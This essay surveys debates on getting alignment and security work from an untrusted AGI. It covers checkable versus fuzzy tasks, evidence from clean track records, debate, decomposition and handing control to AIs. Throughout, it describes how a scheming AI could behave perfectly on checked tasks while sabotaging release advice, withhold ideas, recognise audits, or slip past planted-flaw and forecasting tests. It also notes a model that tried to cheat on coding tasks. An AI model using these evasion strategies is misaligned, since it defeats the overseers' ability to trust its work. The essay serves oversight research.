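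Early success with checkable tasks could make approval even less reliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a helpful track record made AI advisers, but not human ones, more persuasive. Being right gave human advisers a clearer advantage than it gave AI ones. So after a year of correct proofs from the AGI, an operator may find its release advice more convincing, even though the proofs are no evidence about its judgement on releases. To reduce this risk, she could give the memo to reviewers who don't know who wrote it or how well the author has done before.

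### Judgement inside crisp tasks

The ordering proposal assumes that an operator can hand over the crisp tasks and keep back the fuzzy ones. The many small decisions in automated red teaming already cast doubt on this. One critic of Leike's crisp-to-fuzzy scale goes further, arguing that fuzzy judgement is spread throughout the work and can't be isolated and audited. For example, an AI that writes the code for an experiment decides how to lay it out so that people can read it, which results to plot and which odd patterns to mention. Checking every such choice would take too much work.

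The critic also expects the choices to get worse as AI systems move beyond what people can do. Human mathematicians write explanations of their proofs, for example, and an AI can learn from these how a good explanation relates to a proof. No such explanations exist for work that no human has done, so developers would have to rely more on what people happen to prefer.

The objection is strong for the experiment on honesty, because an operator who assigns it as a checkable task also lets the AGI decide which of a hundred possible graphs to show her. It is much weaker for the encryption proof. The AGI makes many choices there too, but the kernel rejects any that lead to a false step, and the rest affect only the proof's length or readability. For tested code, the objection's strength is somewhere in between. There is no sharp line between crisp and fuzzy tasks, but the order of the operator's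 four jobs stays much the same.

Bad judgement in testable work also tends to leave evidence that can expose it. If the AGI leaves out an awkward graph, the data still exist, and another researcher can plot them. Carlsmith similarly argues that people have to interpret the results of alignment experiments, but an interpretation usually implies further predictions that they can test. He also asks whether Einstein could have led physicists to accept a false theory while they were watching for that. He leaves the question open, but thinks that experiments and formal methods leave a saboteur much less room than verbal argument does.

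Carlsmith thinks human judgement is somewhat informative even for verbal argument. He asks readers to recall their own thinking about philosophy or politics, including while reading his essay. Philosophers often agree about which arguments are good work even when they disagree about the conclusions. He adds that evaluation at this stage only has to be good enough to get work at the level of the best human experts from an AI that can produce it, and doesn't have to identify the truth.

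A weak signal can be useful if the adviser is honest. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of good advice and 60% of bad advice, and the operator starts at even odds. One approval raises her confidence that the advice is good to about 57%. If five reviewers with independent judgement all approve, it rises to about 81%. But if a deceptive AGI could write bad advice that reviewers approved as often as good advice, the five approvals would leave her confidence at 50%.

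## Whether checkable tasks can do enough good

An operator could give her AGI only checkable tasks, reject every bad output, and still be in as much danger as before. She might collect a thousand correct proofs while another developer released a dangerous system. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith asks first whether AI can do alignment research safely, and then separately whether it can do enough of it.

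### No checkable plan that saves the world

Yudkowsky gives the bleakest answer in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that he first published in 2022. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) He claims that no output of an AGI is both checkable by people and enough to save the world. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Soon after one developer can build a dangerous AGI, several others will be able to. Someone therefore has to use an early AGI for a "pivotal" act, one big enough to stop the rest.
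2. If people knew how to carry out such an act, they could do it now. The AGI must know something about the world that they don't.
3. Without that knowledge, people can't work out everything the AGI's plan would do, so they can't check it in advance.
4. They can't just try the plan and see, because a failure could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky illustrates how much power he has in mind with an AGI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and thinks it slightly overstates what would be necessary. He says an AI that is safe only because it does so little is like a sponge, which is harmless but won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He doesn't require certainty that a powerful AGI is safe, and would accept one that had less than an even chance of killing over a billion people.

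Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* raises a similar doubt about an AI that only tells people which theorems have proofs. The entry advises anyone proposing such a restricted AI to say exactly how they would use it to save the world, because the uses they think of will often be either not very safe or not very useful.

People can check some outputs even when they don't know how to produce them. Even if nobody at the hospital knows how to prove that its encryption protocol is secure, the kernel can check the AGI's proof, however new the ideas in it are. People can also check some things without understanding them. A commenter on one of Wentworth's posts gives the example of the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which were hard to design but could be tested in an ordinary clinical trial.

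Yudkowsky's own comparison shows where the step does hold. A thirteenth-century engineer shown the design of an air conditioner wouldn't see why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics that nobody then knew. He could still build one and feel the air, since a faulty air conditioner does little harm. He couldn't safely test a machine that might kill everyone the first time it ran. So the argument is strong against a single enormous plan that nobody can try on a small scale, but much weaker against an output that has an exact specification or can be tried safely. Much therefore depends on whether anything less than an enormous plan would be enough.

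### Many modest gains

In his 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided and thinks none is needed. Aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. Together these could greatly reduce the risk without any one of them being decisive. He adds that every state would see a company powerful enough to impose its will on the world as a threat to its existence, and would respond accordingly.

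He also calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because he thinks checking is much easier than doing in nearly every area of research and development. A commenter who agrees points out that testing a quantum computer is much easier than building one. Someone could build hardware that only looked useful, but the commenter thinks this would be harder than building hardware that worked. Another commenter replies with the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted a flawed proof of it for eleven years, although the proof's author wasn't trying to deceive them.

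Small gains can certainly add up. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% a year, and ten checkable projects each remove a tenth of whatever risk remains. The yearly risk is then

10% × 0.9^10 ≈ 3.5%.

Over five years, the total risk falls from 41% to 16%, although no single project makes much difference. Over twenty years, it falls from 88% to 51%, which is still high. Modest gains like these provide more time, but something else has to end the dangerous period.

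The calculation also assumes that each project reduces every part of the risk. If 6 of the 10 percentage points come from a source that none of the projects affects, such as developers misjudging their own models, the yearly risk falls only to about 7.4%, and more projects of the same kind couldn't get it below 6%.

Christiano's list assumes *aligned* AI systems, which the operator of an untrusted AGI can't assume she has. Some of the list doesn't need that assumption. If the AGI designs an experiment in which a model deceives its users, other people can repeat it, so the demonstration is convincing no matter who designed it. People can also partly check work that closes security holes a hostile AI could use. Alignment research is the hardest item to keep. Christiano expects people to learn a lot from experiments, but also to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level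 questions. AI products can be valuable before anyone has solved alignment, so commercial failures won't force developers to solve it in time.

The ordering proposal works only if the checkable tasks leave people better placed for what follows. They don't have to be sufficient on their own, because the fuzzy tasks come afterwards. But if they only use up the available time, Yudkowsky's objection succeeds even if he is wrong about pivotal acts.

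### Properties that a buyer can't check

Wentworth's objection, which doesn't depend on pivotal acts, is that people can easily buy the properties they can easily check, but those often leave out properties they care about. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he claims that most of the things he has bought for his house have faults that he didn't notice at the time and would gladly have paid to avoid. In the comments, he describes a desk where the screen is at a slightly wrong angle. He adjusts without thinking, then his neck hurts hours later and he has to work out why. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects the same problem with alignment research that people delegate to AI.

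Several commenters defend the slogan that checking is easier than doing. One says he can tell that his pepper grinder grinds pepper but has no idea how to make one. Another points out that a refrigerator with hidden faults is a counterexample only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than finding the faults. Both are fair defences of the slogan, but an operator needs to know whether a passed check is enough, however easy the check was.

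Another commenter accuses Wentworth of treating the claim that some properties are hard to verify as if it were the claim that most important ones are. Wentworth answers that one such property is enough, because if people will die unless a system has it, and they can't verify it, they can't safely delegate the job of aligning the system. His candidates are whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new cases the way ours does. The commenter replies that strategic deception takes many forms, that people can detect some of them, and that developers who find one can change how they train the next model.

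An example with invented numbers shows what each of them has right. Suppose a system needs ten independent properties to be safe. Nine each have a 90% chance of being present, and the tenth has a 30% chance. Without any checks, the system has about a 12% chance of being safe (0.9^9 × 0.3). If developers can check the first nine perfectly and fix whatever they find, the chance rises to 30%. That is a large improvement, but these checks can't raise the chance further because they don't cover the tenth property.

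Most of this dispute is about delegating the production of a safe AI. A proof or a hospital program can be good even if the system that wrote it is deceptive. One commenter in the thread comes close to the ordering proposal, arguing that a sensible overseer would assume the AI might be misaligned, give it tasks that are particularly easy to verify, and act on the results only when that is worthwhile on balance. Wentworth's objection is strongest when the operator tries to get from those tasks to a system she can trust. (Some commenters also deny that he describes Christiano's views correctly. Christiano himself didn't reply.)

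### The client who doesn't know what to ask for

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth attributes the difficulty of outsourcing to the client's ignorance. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make her understand why this is impossible. A less honest expert might have delivered something that looked right to her, and she couldn't have learned from the failure because she wouldn't have noticed it.

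Wentworth's example with AI is a failure that involves no dishonesty. Somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. The model answers by predicting what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss therefore trusts the answer, even though it wasn't a prediction of whether people would be happy. He expects real failures to be subtler.

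A commenter objects that this would rule out most office work, since people routinely delegate thinking, and no individual could design a whole iPhone. Wentworth replies that delegation usually works because the client could have done that part of the work herself, or because the product is fairly standard and other experts can spot a bad one. His uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for a custom app to keep track of his customers, and it turned out badly. Someone else points out that the uncle could tell the app was slow and buggy without knowing how to program. But he couldn't afford to keep paying developers until he found a good one.

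Another commenter suggests that a client can buy anything experts can make, provided she can recognise success and offer a suitable reward. John F. Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the Moon without knowing how to build a rocket. Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because nobody had yet invented a standard method for testing whether a medicine worked.

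Working out how to check an output can take more effort than producing it. In a separate discussion of Leike's 2022 proposal, a commenter guesses that designing AES, a widely used encryption method, took about a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning what makes such a method good. If that is right, an AGI that only designs ciphers would save them only that tenth.

But if people can't recognise good alignment research, they may not be able to do it either, and then refusing to delegate it wouldn't help. In an example from the same discussion, 2^200 possible documents would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, but only 2^100 of those are right. A system that picks at random from the promising ones has a 1 in 2^100 chance of picking a right one. One participant objects that the same numbers apply to people, who do sometimes have good ideas. The reply is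 that people don't pick at random from whatever looks good. They know how they arrived at an idea, and honest people haven't chosen it because it is persuasive.

Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more about the subject, which he expects to help gradually even if she never becomes an expert. If the operator and her colleagues study alignment while the AGI works through its checkable tasks, they will be better able to judge the fuzzy work later. They probably won't improve in this way if they spend all their time checking proofs about databases.

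### Four candidates for early work

**Verified replacements for critical software.** *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes machine-checkable proofs for AGI and the infrastructure around it. It argues that malicious AGIs will very probably find and exploit weaknesses in any system that hasn't been proved safe, but that people can rely on a valid proof even if an unaligned AGI wrote it. For the hospital, this might mean a records server with a proof that no outside request can retrieve a record without permission.

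The proof would cover the program and the attacks in its specification, but not a nurse who gives away her password, a hardware fault, or a mistake about who should have permission. Wentworth doubts that the method saves much work, because writing a formal specification of exactly what he wants tends to take at least as long as writing the program. Philipp's experience is more encouraging, since the specifications he reviewed were only about 4% as long as the code and proofs that his agents wrote from them. But those specifications were for a certificate checker, which has an unusually exact job, while a hospital's rules about who may see what are full of exceptions.

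**Repair of known vulnerabilities.** The operator can check a repair by running the attack before and after it, then running the old tests to see whether anything else has broken. The repairs to the solvers that Philipp tested are a small example. A successful repair removes one way for attackers to get in. A repair is often short enough for a careful person to read in full, which makes it a safer job for an untrusted AGI than writing a whole program.

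When an operator tests a software patch by trying an attack, the test covers only that attack. A similar attack might still work, and a saboteur could hide a new vulnerability in the patch. Attackers can also use the published patch to find the old vulnerability. If 1,000 hospitals use the software and 800 install the patch in the first month, the other 200 may be in more danger than before. Searching for unknown vulnerabilities carries a different risk, because the AGI would be giving people a list of flaws they could use in attacks.

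**Better proof and testing tools** are attractive because they can lower the miss rate on many later tasks, as Philipp's certificate checkers do for solvers' answers. A proof can show that the checker itself meets its specification, but the operator still has to trust that specification and the unverified code around the checker. The tools also give her little help with release advice, because she would still have to work out what to prove about it.

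In empirical safety research, the closest existing example is the agents that reduced ten known faults in small language models. Their scores were easy to check, and fewer such faults would directly reduce some of the danger. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer might well do before releasing a model. They also note that someone has to choose suitable test questions again for each model, because the questions become too easy as models improve.

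The first two candidates mostly limit the harm that a hostile AI or a human attacker could do. Better tools make later work easier to check, and safety research might make the AI itself less hostile. If most of the danger comes from a developer trusting a model it shouldn't, the hospital would gain little even from perfect software.

### Research that makes AI more capable

Ordering tasks by how easily people can check them might also wrongly put capabilities research ahead of safety research. Developers can directly measure whether a model has become more capable, but safety researchers, as Bowkis and colleagues explain, have to use indirect measures, such as behavioural tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply.

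Griffin points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that benchmark scores eventually settle even vague questions about capabilities, such as whether a research idea is any good. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that companies can go by revenue too, and can recover from a failed attempt to make a better model. An operator who gave her AGI every checkable research task might therefore make AI much more powerful but only slightly safer.

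Checkable software work could contribute to this. In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he now expected much stronger AI performance on very large software tasks that are easy to verify. He also raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He describes these guesses as unstable, but the two changes are consistent, since much of AI research is software work.

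Carlsmith gives some reasons for optimism. Much alignment research is experimental, and the agents that worked on the ten faults were raising test scores just as capabilities researchers do. Carlsmith also argues that the difficulty of judging good work will slow down capabilities research and other sciences, so companies will work hard to overcome it. But he cautions that mistakes in those fields may matter less, so a solution good enough for them may not be good enough for alignment. The solutions may also come too late if AI speeds up AI research well before it speeds up the rest of science.

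Griffin notes that the two kinds of research have no common measure of speed. What matters is whether researchers have solved alignment for a given level of ability by the time systems reach that level. Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers need 24 months to make the next type of system safe, while its developers need 36 months to build it. Now an AGI does all the checkable work in both fields ten times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed. (These numbers are invented, and assume that people can't do the two parts at the same time.)

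| Share of work that is checkable | Months until safety is ready | Months until the system is ready |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI help | 24 | 36 |
| Half of safety, all of capabilities | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| Half of safety, 70% of capabilities | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| Half of safety, AGI barred from capabilities | 13.2 | 36 |

If all capabilities research is checkable, a 12-month lead for safety becomes a delay of nearly 10 months, even though safety research has become much faster. If 30% of capabilities research is hard to check, safety is ready just in time. Carlsmith's point could therefore make a large difference, but only if a fair share of capabilities research is hard to check, and nobody has a good estimate of that share.

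The gap may also look larger than it is. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* warns that models' ability at hard-to-verify work, such as thinking of research ideas, could be growing without clear signs in daily use, and then seem to appear suddenly. Its author has been developing benchmarks to detect partial progress. If they work, some safety research that now seems too vague to measure may prove measurable, though the benchmarks would also help capabilities researchers.

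### Ranking checkable tasks by their effect on risk

The last row of the table suggests adding a rule to the ordering. An operator should let the AGI do a task early only if people can check it, and should rank the tasks that qualify by their effect on risk. Under that rule, the operator would turn down a task whose main result is a more capable AI, however easy it is to check.

For each remaining task, she could estimate how much danger it would remove, subtract any danger it would add by speeding up AI progress, and divide the result by the expert hours needed to check it. The points in this example are arbitrary.

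| Task | Hours to check | Danger removed | Danger added | Net danger removed per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster code for training AI | 10 | 0 | 5 | −50 |
| Repair of twenty known holes | 40 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Better proof tools | 100 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Experiment on honesty | 200 | 30 | 6 | 12 |

The four tasks are listed from the least checking needed to the most, so an operator who considered only checking would start with the training code. If she considered the effect on risk instead, she would refuse that task and start with the experiment, which needs the most checking. The proof tools add some danger because a better checker also gives developers a better way to score programs when training AI to write them. The experiment might add some too, because a method for making a model more honest could also make it more useful, which would encourage companies to release it sooner.

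Estimating these effects is a fuzzy task, so the operator shouldn't give it to the AGI. A schemer could use the estimates to steer her towards harmless-looking work that never threatens its plans. People would have to make the estimates instead, and they would probably do it badly. If the experiment removes 18 points of danger instead of 30, its score falls from 12 to 6 and it drops from first place to third. The repairs come first or second either way, so she could reasonably start with those while people she trusts argue about the experiment.

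Her refusal to speed up capabilities research also doesn't stop anyone else from doing so. If a rival gives its own AGI the training code, the system could still be ready in 3.6 months. The commenter who compared alignment with revenue concludes that only laws or strong social pressure could remove that risk, and Carlsmith largely agrees. An operator acting alone can at least avoid adding to the risk and favour safety work whose results other developers could check and use.

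## When to move on to tasks that cannot be checked

After a year of checkable work, the operator's AGI has delivered 1,000 proofs, programs and experiments, and her checkers have accepted every one. She now has to decide whether this record is a good reason to trust the AGI's advice on releasing the language model.

### What a thousand clean results show

The answer depends on what a bad system would have done. Suppose she began with a 10% suspicion that the AGI was scheming, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that an honest system would have passed every check. After 1,000 clean results, Bayes' rule gives the odds of scheming as

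(1 / 9) × P(1,000 clean results | scheming).

Suppose an AGI has a 10% chance of being a schemer, and it then completes 1,000 checked tasks without being caught cheating. If a schemer would cheat on 1% of checked tasks and always get caught, its chance of a clean record would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The probability that the AGI is a schemer then falls to about 5 in a million. But if a schemer would behave perfectly whenever people can check its work, it would always have a clean record, so the probability would stay at 10% even after another million clean results.

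| What a schemer would do on checked tasks | Probability of scheming after 100 clean results | After 1,000 clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat on 1% and always get caught | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| Cheat on 1% and get caught half the time | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| Cheat on 0.1% and always get caught | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| Equally likely to follow the first row or never cheat | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Never cheat | 10% | 10% |

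The fourth row is more realistic than the first, because the operator doesn't know which kind of schemer she might have. She can soon rule out the careless kind from her record. After that, a longer record gives her no new evidence, and the probability levels off at about 5%.

A good record on checkable tasks is evidence that a system is trustworthy only to the extent that an untrustworthy one would have acted differently. A capable schemer has little reason to cheat on a proof, because the proof checker would reject a false step and the operator would stop trusting the system. Bad release advice could gain it much more at much less risk, and it can easily tell a strategy memo from a theorem.

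An evaluator would learn more from tasks that look uncheckable but have an answer she already knows. Redwood Research suggests using unpublished conceptual research, since an AI can't have read it. If a scheming AI sabotages one in ten uncheckable tasks and can't tell these tests from real work, it has about an 88% chance of sabotaging at least one of 20 tests. But an AI that sabotaged only the release decision would still pass them all.

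Even if she could rule out scheming, 1,000 good proofs would be little evidence that the AGI has good judgement. The agents that produced the two conference papers also did their engineering well, but both papers were rejected.

### Using checkable work to improve the checks

The results of checkable work can also help people judge work that is harder to check, and Carlsmith's plan depends on this. AIs would first automate empirical safety research, which people can judge fairly well. They would then run very large numbers of experiments to improve how people judge conceptual research.

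Researchers could test whether AI assistance helps people reach answers that experts already have. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. They could test forecasting by asking about events that happened after the training data ends. Carlsmith also suggests building a simulated society, asking the AI what a policy would do there, and running the simulation to check its answer.

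Automated researchers could also study how behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. The physics problems of increasing difficulty are a small example. The researchers could observe a model in a huge range of situations, look for rules that predict what it does, and see how different training changes those rules.

The last is tools that reveal a model's reasoning. Some would look inside the model, and others would test whether its written reasoning reflects what determined its answer. Carlsmith also hopes developers can build AI systems from separate parts, so that people can follow the planning even if they can't see inside each part.

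Deciding whether to trust an AI with conceptual research is itself partly a conceptual question. Carlsmith denies that this creates a vicious circle, because people wouldn't necessarily have to do a lot of physics to build an AI that automates physics. He accepts that somebody has to combine the evidence into a judgement that the system is safe. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without much AI help, but he doesn't rule out that they can't. If they did need a lot of help, it would have to come from some other AI, since the one they were building wouldn't yet exist.

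The comparison with physics slightly understates how hard it would be to check an AI philosopher. Its builders could not test its theories in a laboratory, as they could with an AI physicist, so they would have to rely on methods that had worked in other subjects.

A schemer could distort the studies of how behaviour carries over and withhold its best ideas for exposing schemers, but it would do less damage to experiments that other people can repeat. Carlsmith's first choice would be to find another plan, such as slowing the development of more capable AI. If people had to use possible schemers, he would prefer to give them experimental and formal work as a temporary measure, to learn enough to rule out scheming in later systems.

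When he wrote this in April 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. He also thought that the first models able to automate research might be similar to them if they arrived soon. Some people he has spoken to expect instead that any AI able to do serious science will start asking what it really wants and turn against people. He points out that this view strongly predicts that non-scheming AIs will be able to do little science.

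### Training on easier stand-ins

The AI Security Institute's paper gives a much less hopeful view of the step from easy tasks to hard ones. Suppose developers want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably check its designs, so they instead train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can check. The skill might carry over to designing experiments, because an AI that predicts the results well may have learned what makes models behave as they do.

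The AI might also have learned only how models score on those tests. If the tests count "I'm not sure" as honest even when a model knows the answer, the AI will accurately predict the flawed scores and may build the same flaw into its own designs. To find out which has happened, someone would have to judge the designs, and the developers chose a stand-in because they couldn't do that. Bowkis and colleagues see only two solutions. Researchers could develop a theory good enough to predict how training carries over, or get better at judging the real task.

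They also reject a more casual hope, that training on more and more checkable tasks will eventually produce good judgement everywhere. Models write well even though writing is a fuzzy task, but people can tell good writing from bad, so developers could train on their verdicts directly. Models' skill at writing is therefore weak evidence that they will do well on tasks where people's verdicts are unreliable.

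As a partial answer, Redwood Research suggests measuring how much the quality of supervision matters on tasks where people can still measure it. Suppose developers train three copies of a model, with reviewers who spend one, four and sixteen hours on each answer, and then have a much more careful panel mark the results. If the panel approves 70%, 80% and 90% of the answers, the model depends heavily on its reviewers and will probably do badly on tasks they can't judge. If it approves 88%, 89% and 90%, there is more reason to hope the model will do well on those tasks. These numbers are invented, and Redwood doesn't expect real results to be this tidy. The developers would also still be extrapolating to tasks that no panel can mark.

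An older experiment shows how misleading it can be to extrapolate from one kind of task to another. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes work at OpenAI in which small models supervised larger ones from the GPT-4 family. On a range of language tasks, the larger model often did much better than its supervisor, even when it was about 10,000 times larger in scale. But it hardly improved on its supervisor at judging which chatbot answers people would prefer, which was the task Leike cared about. Researchers who had seen only the results on the language tasks would have expected far too much improvement on this one. The models are now old, and Leike warned that a small model makes different mistakes from a person.

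### Debate and decomposition

If training on stand-in tasks isn't enough, people need a better way to judge the real task. Researchers have proposed several ways for AI to help, and most split a hard question into easier ones.

Suppose an AI claims that a model is safe to release. It supports the claim with ten others, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for four levels. The bottom level has 10,000 claims, too many for one person to read. In *decomposition*, many people, or AIs trained to imitate them, each judge a few of the bottom claims, and a rule combines their judgments into a verdict on the original claim.

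In a *debate*, the human judge may have to answer only one question. A second AI picks the supporting claim it thinks is false. The first AI defends that claim with the ten claims that support it, the second picks again, and after four rounds they reach a claim small enough for the judge to decide. This works best for a deductive argument, where the conclusion must be true if all the supporting claims are. If the conclusion is false, at least one supporting claim must be false too, so a capable opponent can pick a false claim in every round until they reach one the judge can decide.

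Bowkis and colleagues doubt that either method works for an overall judgement of safety, partly because some of the small questions are still hard. For example, researchers might run an experiment on a small model they deliberately made dishonest, and the judge would have to decide how far the results apply to the large model an operator wants to release. Experts could disagree about that. Splitting the question up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of safety research.

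The other reason is that the claims are rarely simply true or false. Suppose the conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and each is 95% likely. The opponent has no false claim to point to. The conclusion is only about 60% likely (0.95^10) if the claims are independent, but 95% likely if they are either all true or all false. A judge who examined the claims one at a time would answer 95% to every question in both cases, so we couldn't tell from the answers whether the conclusion is 60% or 95% likely.

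Someone therefore has to work out how the claims are linked, and no existing method does this well. A simple correction would not be enough, because a link between the claims makes this conclusion more likely, whereas the shared assumption behind the ten studies in the release memo made their verdict less reliable.

Recent evidence that such methods help people judge fuzzy work is thin. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, of Anthropic, reports that his team spent much of 2025 on oversight methods for hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable answers don't benefit from extra reasoning, so help with reasoning made little difference. If so, those tasks may have been a poor test of the methods. The methods might still work on other tasks, but an operator can't count on them yet.

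Earlier experiments used simpler methods and tasks with definite answers. In one that Leike described in 2024, OpenAI trained models to point out bugs in code. The models missed fewer of the bugs that people had planted. People who used the models to decide whether a program was correct were more accurate on average, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

In another experiment, researchers trained one model to convince a small checker of correct solutions to school maths problems, and a "sneaky" one to convince it of wrong solutions. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Their accuracy fell when researchers trained a model only to be correct. So training can make work easier to check, at least for school maths, but the first model solved fewer problems than it otherwise could have.

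Critics of decomposition also point out that some work has to happen in sequence, so ten people with three months each can't always do what one person can do in six months. One says that a research organisation called Ought tried roughly this kind of division years ago and that it didn't work at all.

Bowkis and colleagues propose much the same tests as Carlsmith. Researchers could give non-experts questions that experts can mark, or use research finished after a model's training data ends. They could also tell one AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and see whether people assisted by AI can find them. Both sides would run these experiments, but they disagree about how much a good result would show about a question with no answer key.

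### Three views of the handover

A developer may eventually want to let AIs do research or make decisions without people checking them. Leike is optimistic about reaching that point, and argues in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence is a set of automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into behaving badly and a third judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did much better in these audits than Anthropic's models from six months earlier. Simple changes to training had almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour.

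A model might do well in audits because it recognises them. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model for signs of this and concluded that recognising audits had only a small effect. They also removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and it ended up less aware and better behaved.

Leike's goal is much the same as in 2022, which is a model that people can trust to do alignment research as well as they do. He expects that alignment researchers can follow such a model's work because it is in their own field. If fuzzy tasks hold the model back, he suggests writing a detailed marking scheme and revising it until it is hard to game. Developers could also let the model try many ideas, keep the interesting results and replicate them many times. He adds that deciding which research is worth doing takes up only a very small part of his team's time.

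These remedies would help with random errors but would do much less about an assumption that every attempt shares. The time a decision takes is also a poor guide to its importance, since an hour spent choosing the wrong honesty test can waste the month that follows. In reply to a similar criticism, Leike has said that most small judgement calls in research don't matter much, and that people will keep evaluating the important results for a while. He was writing before the release of Claude Opus 4.7, which still often tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks.

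A safety researcher has proposed conditions for "passing the buck" to AI, by which he means reaching a point where AIs do most of the research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. AI development could reach that point without anyone deciding that it should. If AIs finish 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, someone who approves them all in an eight-hour shift has less than three seconds for each.

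On his account, passing the buck makes things safer if the AIs are both more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. Developers could test capability by keeping the safety research of 2024 out of an AI's training data and seeing whether it makes the same discoveries. Trustworthiness is harder to test, but he argues that an AI that behaves well in tests resembling the job, and isn't faking, would be unlikely to behave very differently on the job.

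No test can resemble a job that would take people decades, so he suggests working up to it in steps. An AI that people trust with three months' work would help create and test one that can do six months' work, and so on. He compares this to nudging a ball in a bowl. After a small nudge the ball rolls back, just as the AIs would notice and repair whatever had gone wrong, but one hard push could send it over the edge. He doesn't know whether the comparison holds.

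One critic asks how people who can't recognise good arguments could train an AI to produce them. If a foundation always gives its essay prize to the most reassuring entry, an AI trained on its verdicts will learn to be reassuring. The researcher answers that he would train the AI to copy how reasonable people change their minds in response to new evidence, so that it could end up with better views than theirs. Another critic says that training against signs of scheming may only teach an AI to hide them, and that developers mostly won't be able to tell whether it has. The researcher agrees that the main problem is to keep the first AIs in the chain from faking. The operator of an untrusted AGI doesn't know whether it is faking, so she doesn't know whether it can serve as the first AI in the chain.

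Redwood Research sets scheming aside as a separate problem and asks what else a handover would need. It uses "full deference" to mean trusting the AIs with everything, with no way to stop them if they turned out to be hostile. It guesses that, given about a month's lead over other developers, AIs that were good enough to begin with would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks that followed. It is much less confident that people could make the AIs good enough, or know when they were.

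A long trial would help. At 50 times human speed, AIs could do about four years of work in a month. But if the project was mostly conceptual, people might need many months or even years to check it. Redwood Research also accepts that a developer running out of time might reasonably hand over while it is still extremely risky, if every alternative looks worse.

People can also defer one task at a time, trusting an AI fully with some tasks while supervising it on others or doing those themselves. Redwood Research expects this to matter well before full deference, and it suits the operator best. She might let the AGI write the hospital's staff rota unchecked next week, because she can correct a bad one. She would need much more evidence before relying on its release advice, perhaps including good results on similar questions with hidden answers and a clean result from a tool that had already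 exposed models that researchers had trained to scheme. Under all three views, 1,000 sound proofs from the AGI would not by themselves justify relying on that advice.

### Asking for less than a verdict

She can use some of the AGI's strategic ability sooner by asking it for ten different ways to release the model, instead of asking whether to release it in March. Her staff can check whether each option is legal, what it would cost and whether they could reverse it, and the choice stays with them. But they can't check what the AGI left out, and it could offer nine poor options and the one it wants. So her staff should write their own list first, and drop any option whose merits they could judge only by taking the AGI's word.

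She could also give the AGI her own plan and ask what is wrong with it. A good objection points to something people can check. If the AGI says her monitoring system ignores conversations in Welsh, an engineer can check that in an hour. A report of no objections is much less useful, because the AGI may have missed the worst flaw or kept quiet about it.

An overseer could get a rough estimate of how many flaws the AGI misses by planting some in a plan. If she plants 20 and it reports 18, it has missed 10% of that kind. Leike recommends planted flaws for testing oversight methods but warns that it is hard to make them look natural. A scheming AGI could report every flaw it recognised as planted while hiding a real one. It could also criticise only the plans it dislikes, so she should ask for objections to every option, including the one it seems to favour.

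Predictions give her the most to check, as long as the results arrive in time. If the AGI favours a March release, it should be willing to give the probability that outside testers will get past the safeguards within a week, or that any of the first hundred customers will misuse the model within a month. She can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. After 200 forecasts, she could compare the AGI's average score with her staff's.

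Redwood Research likes forecasting as a test because people can check the answers, yet good answers may require much of the same strategic skill as advice that nobody can check. The test is more informative if developers haven't trained the AI to forecast. But a good forecasting record has the same weakness as the 1,000 clean results, since a schemer could forecast honestly 200 times and still lie about the release.

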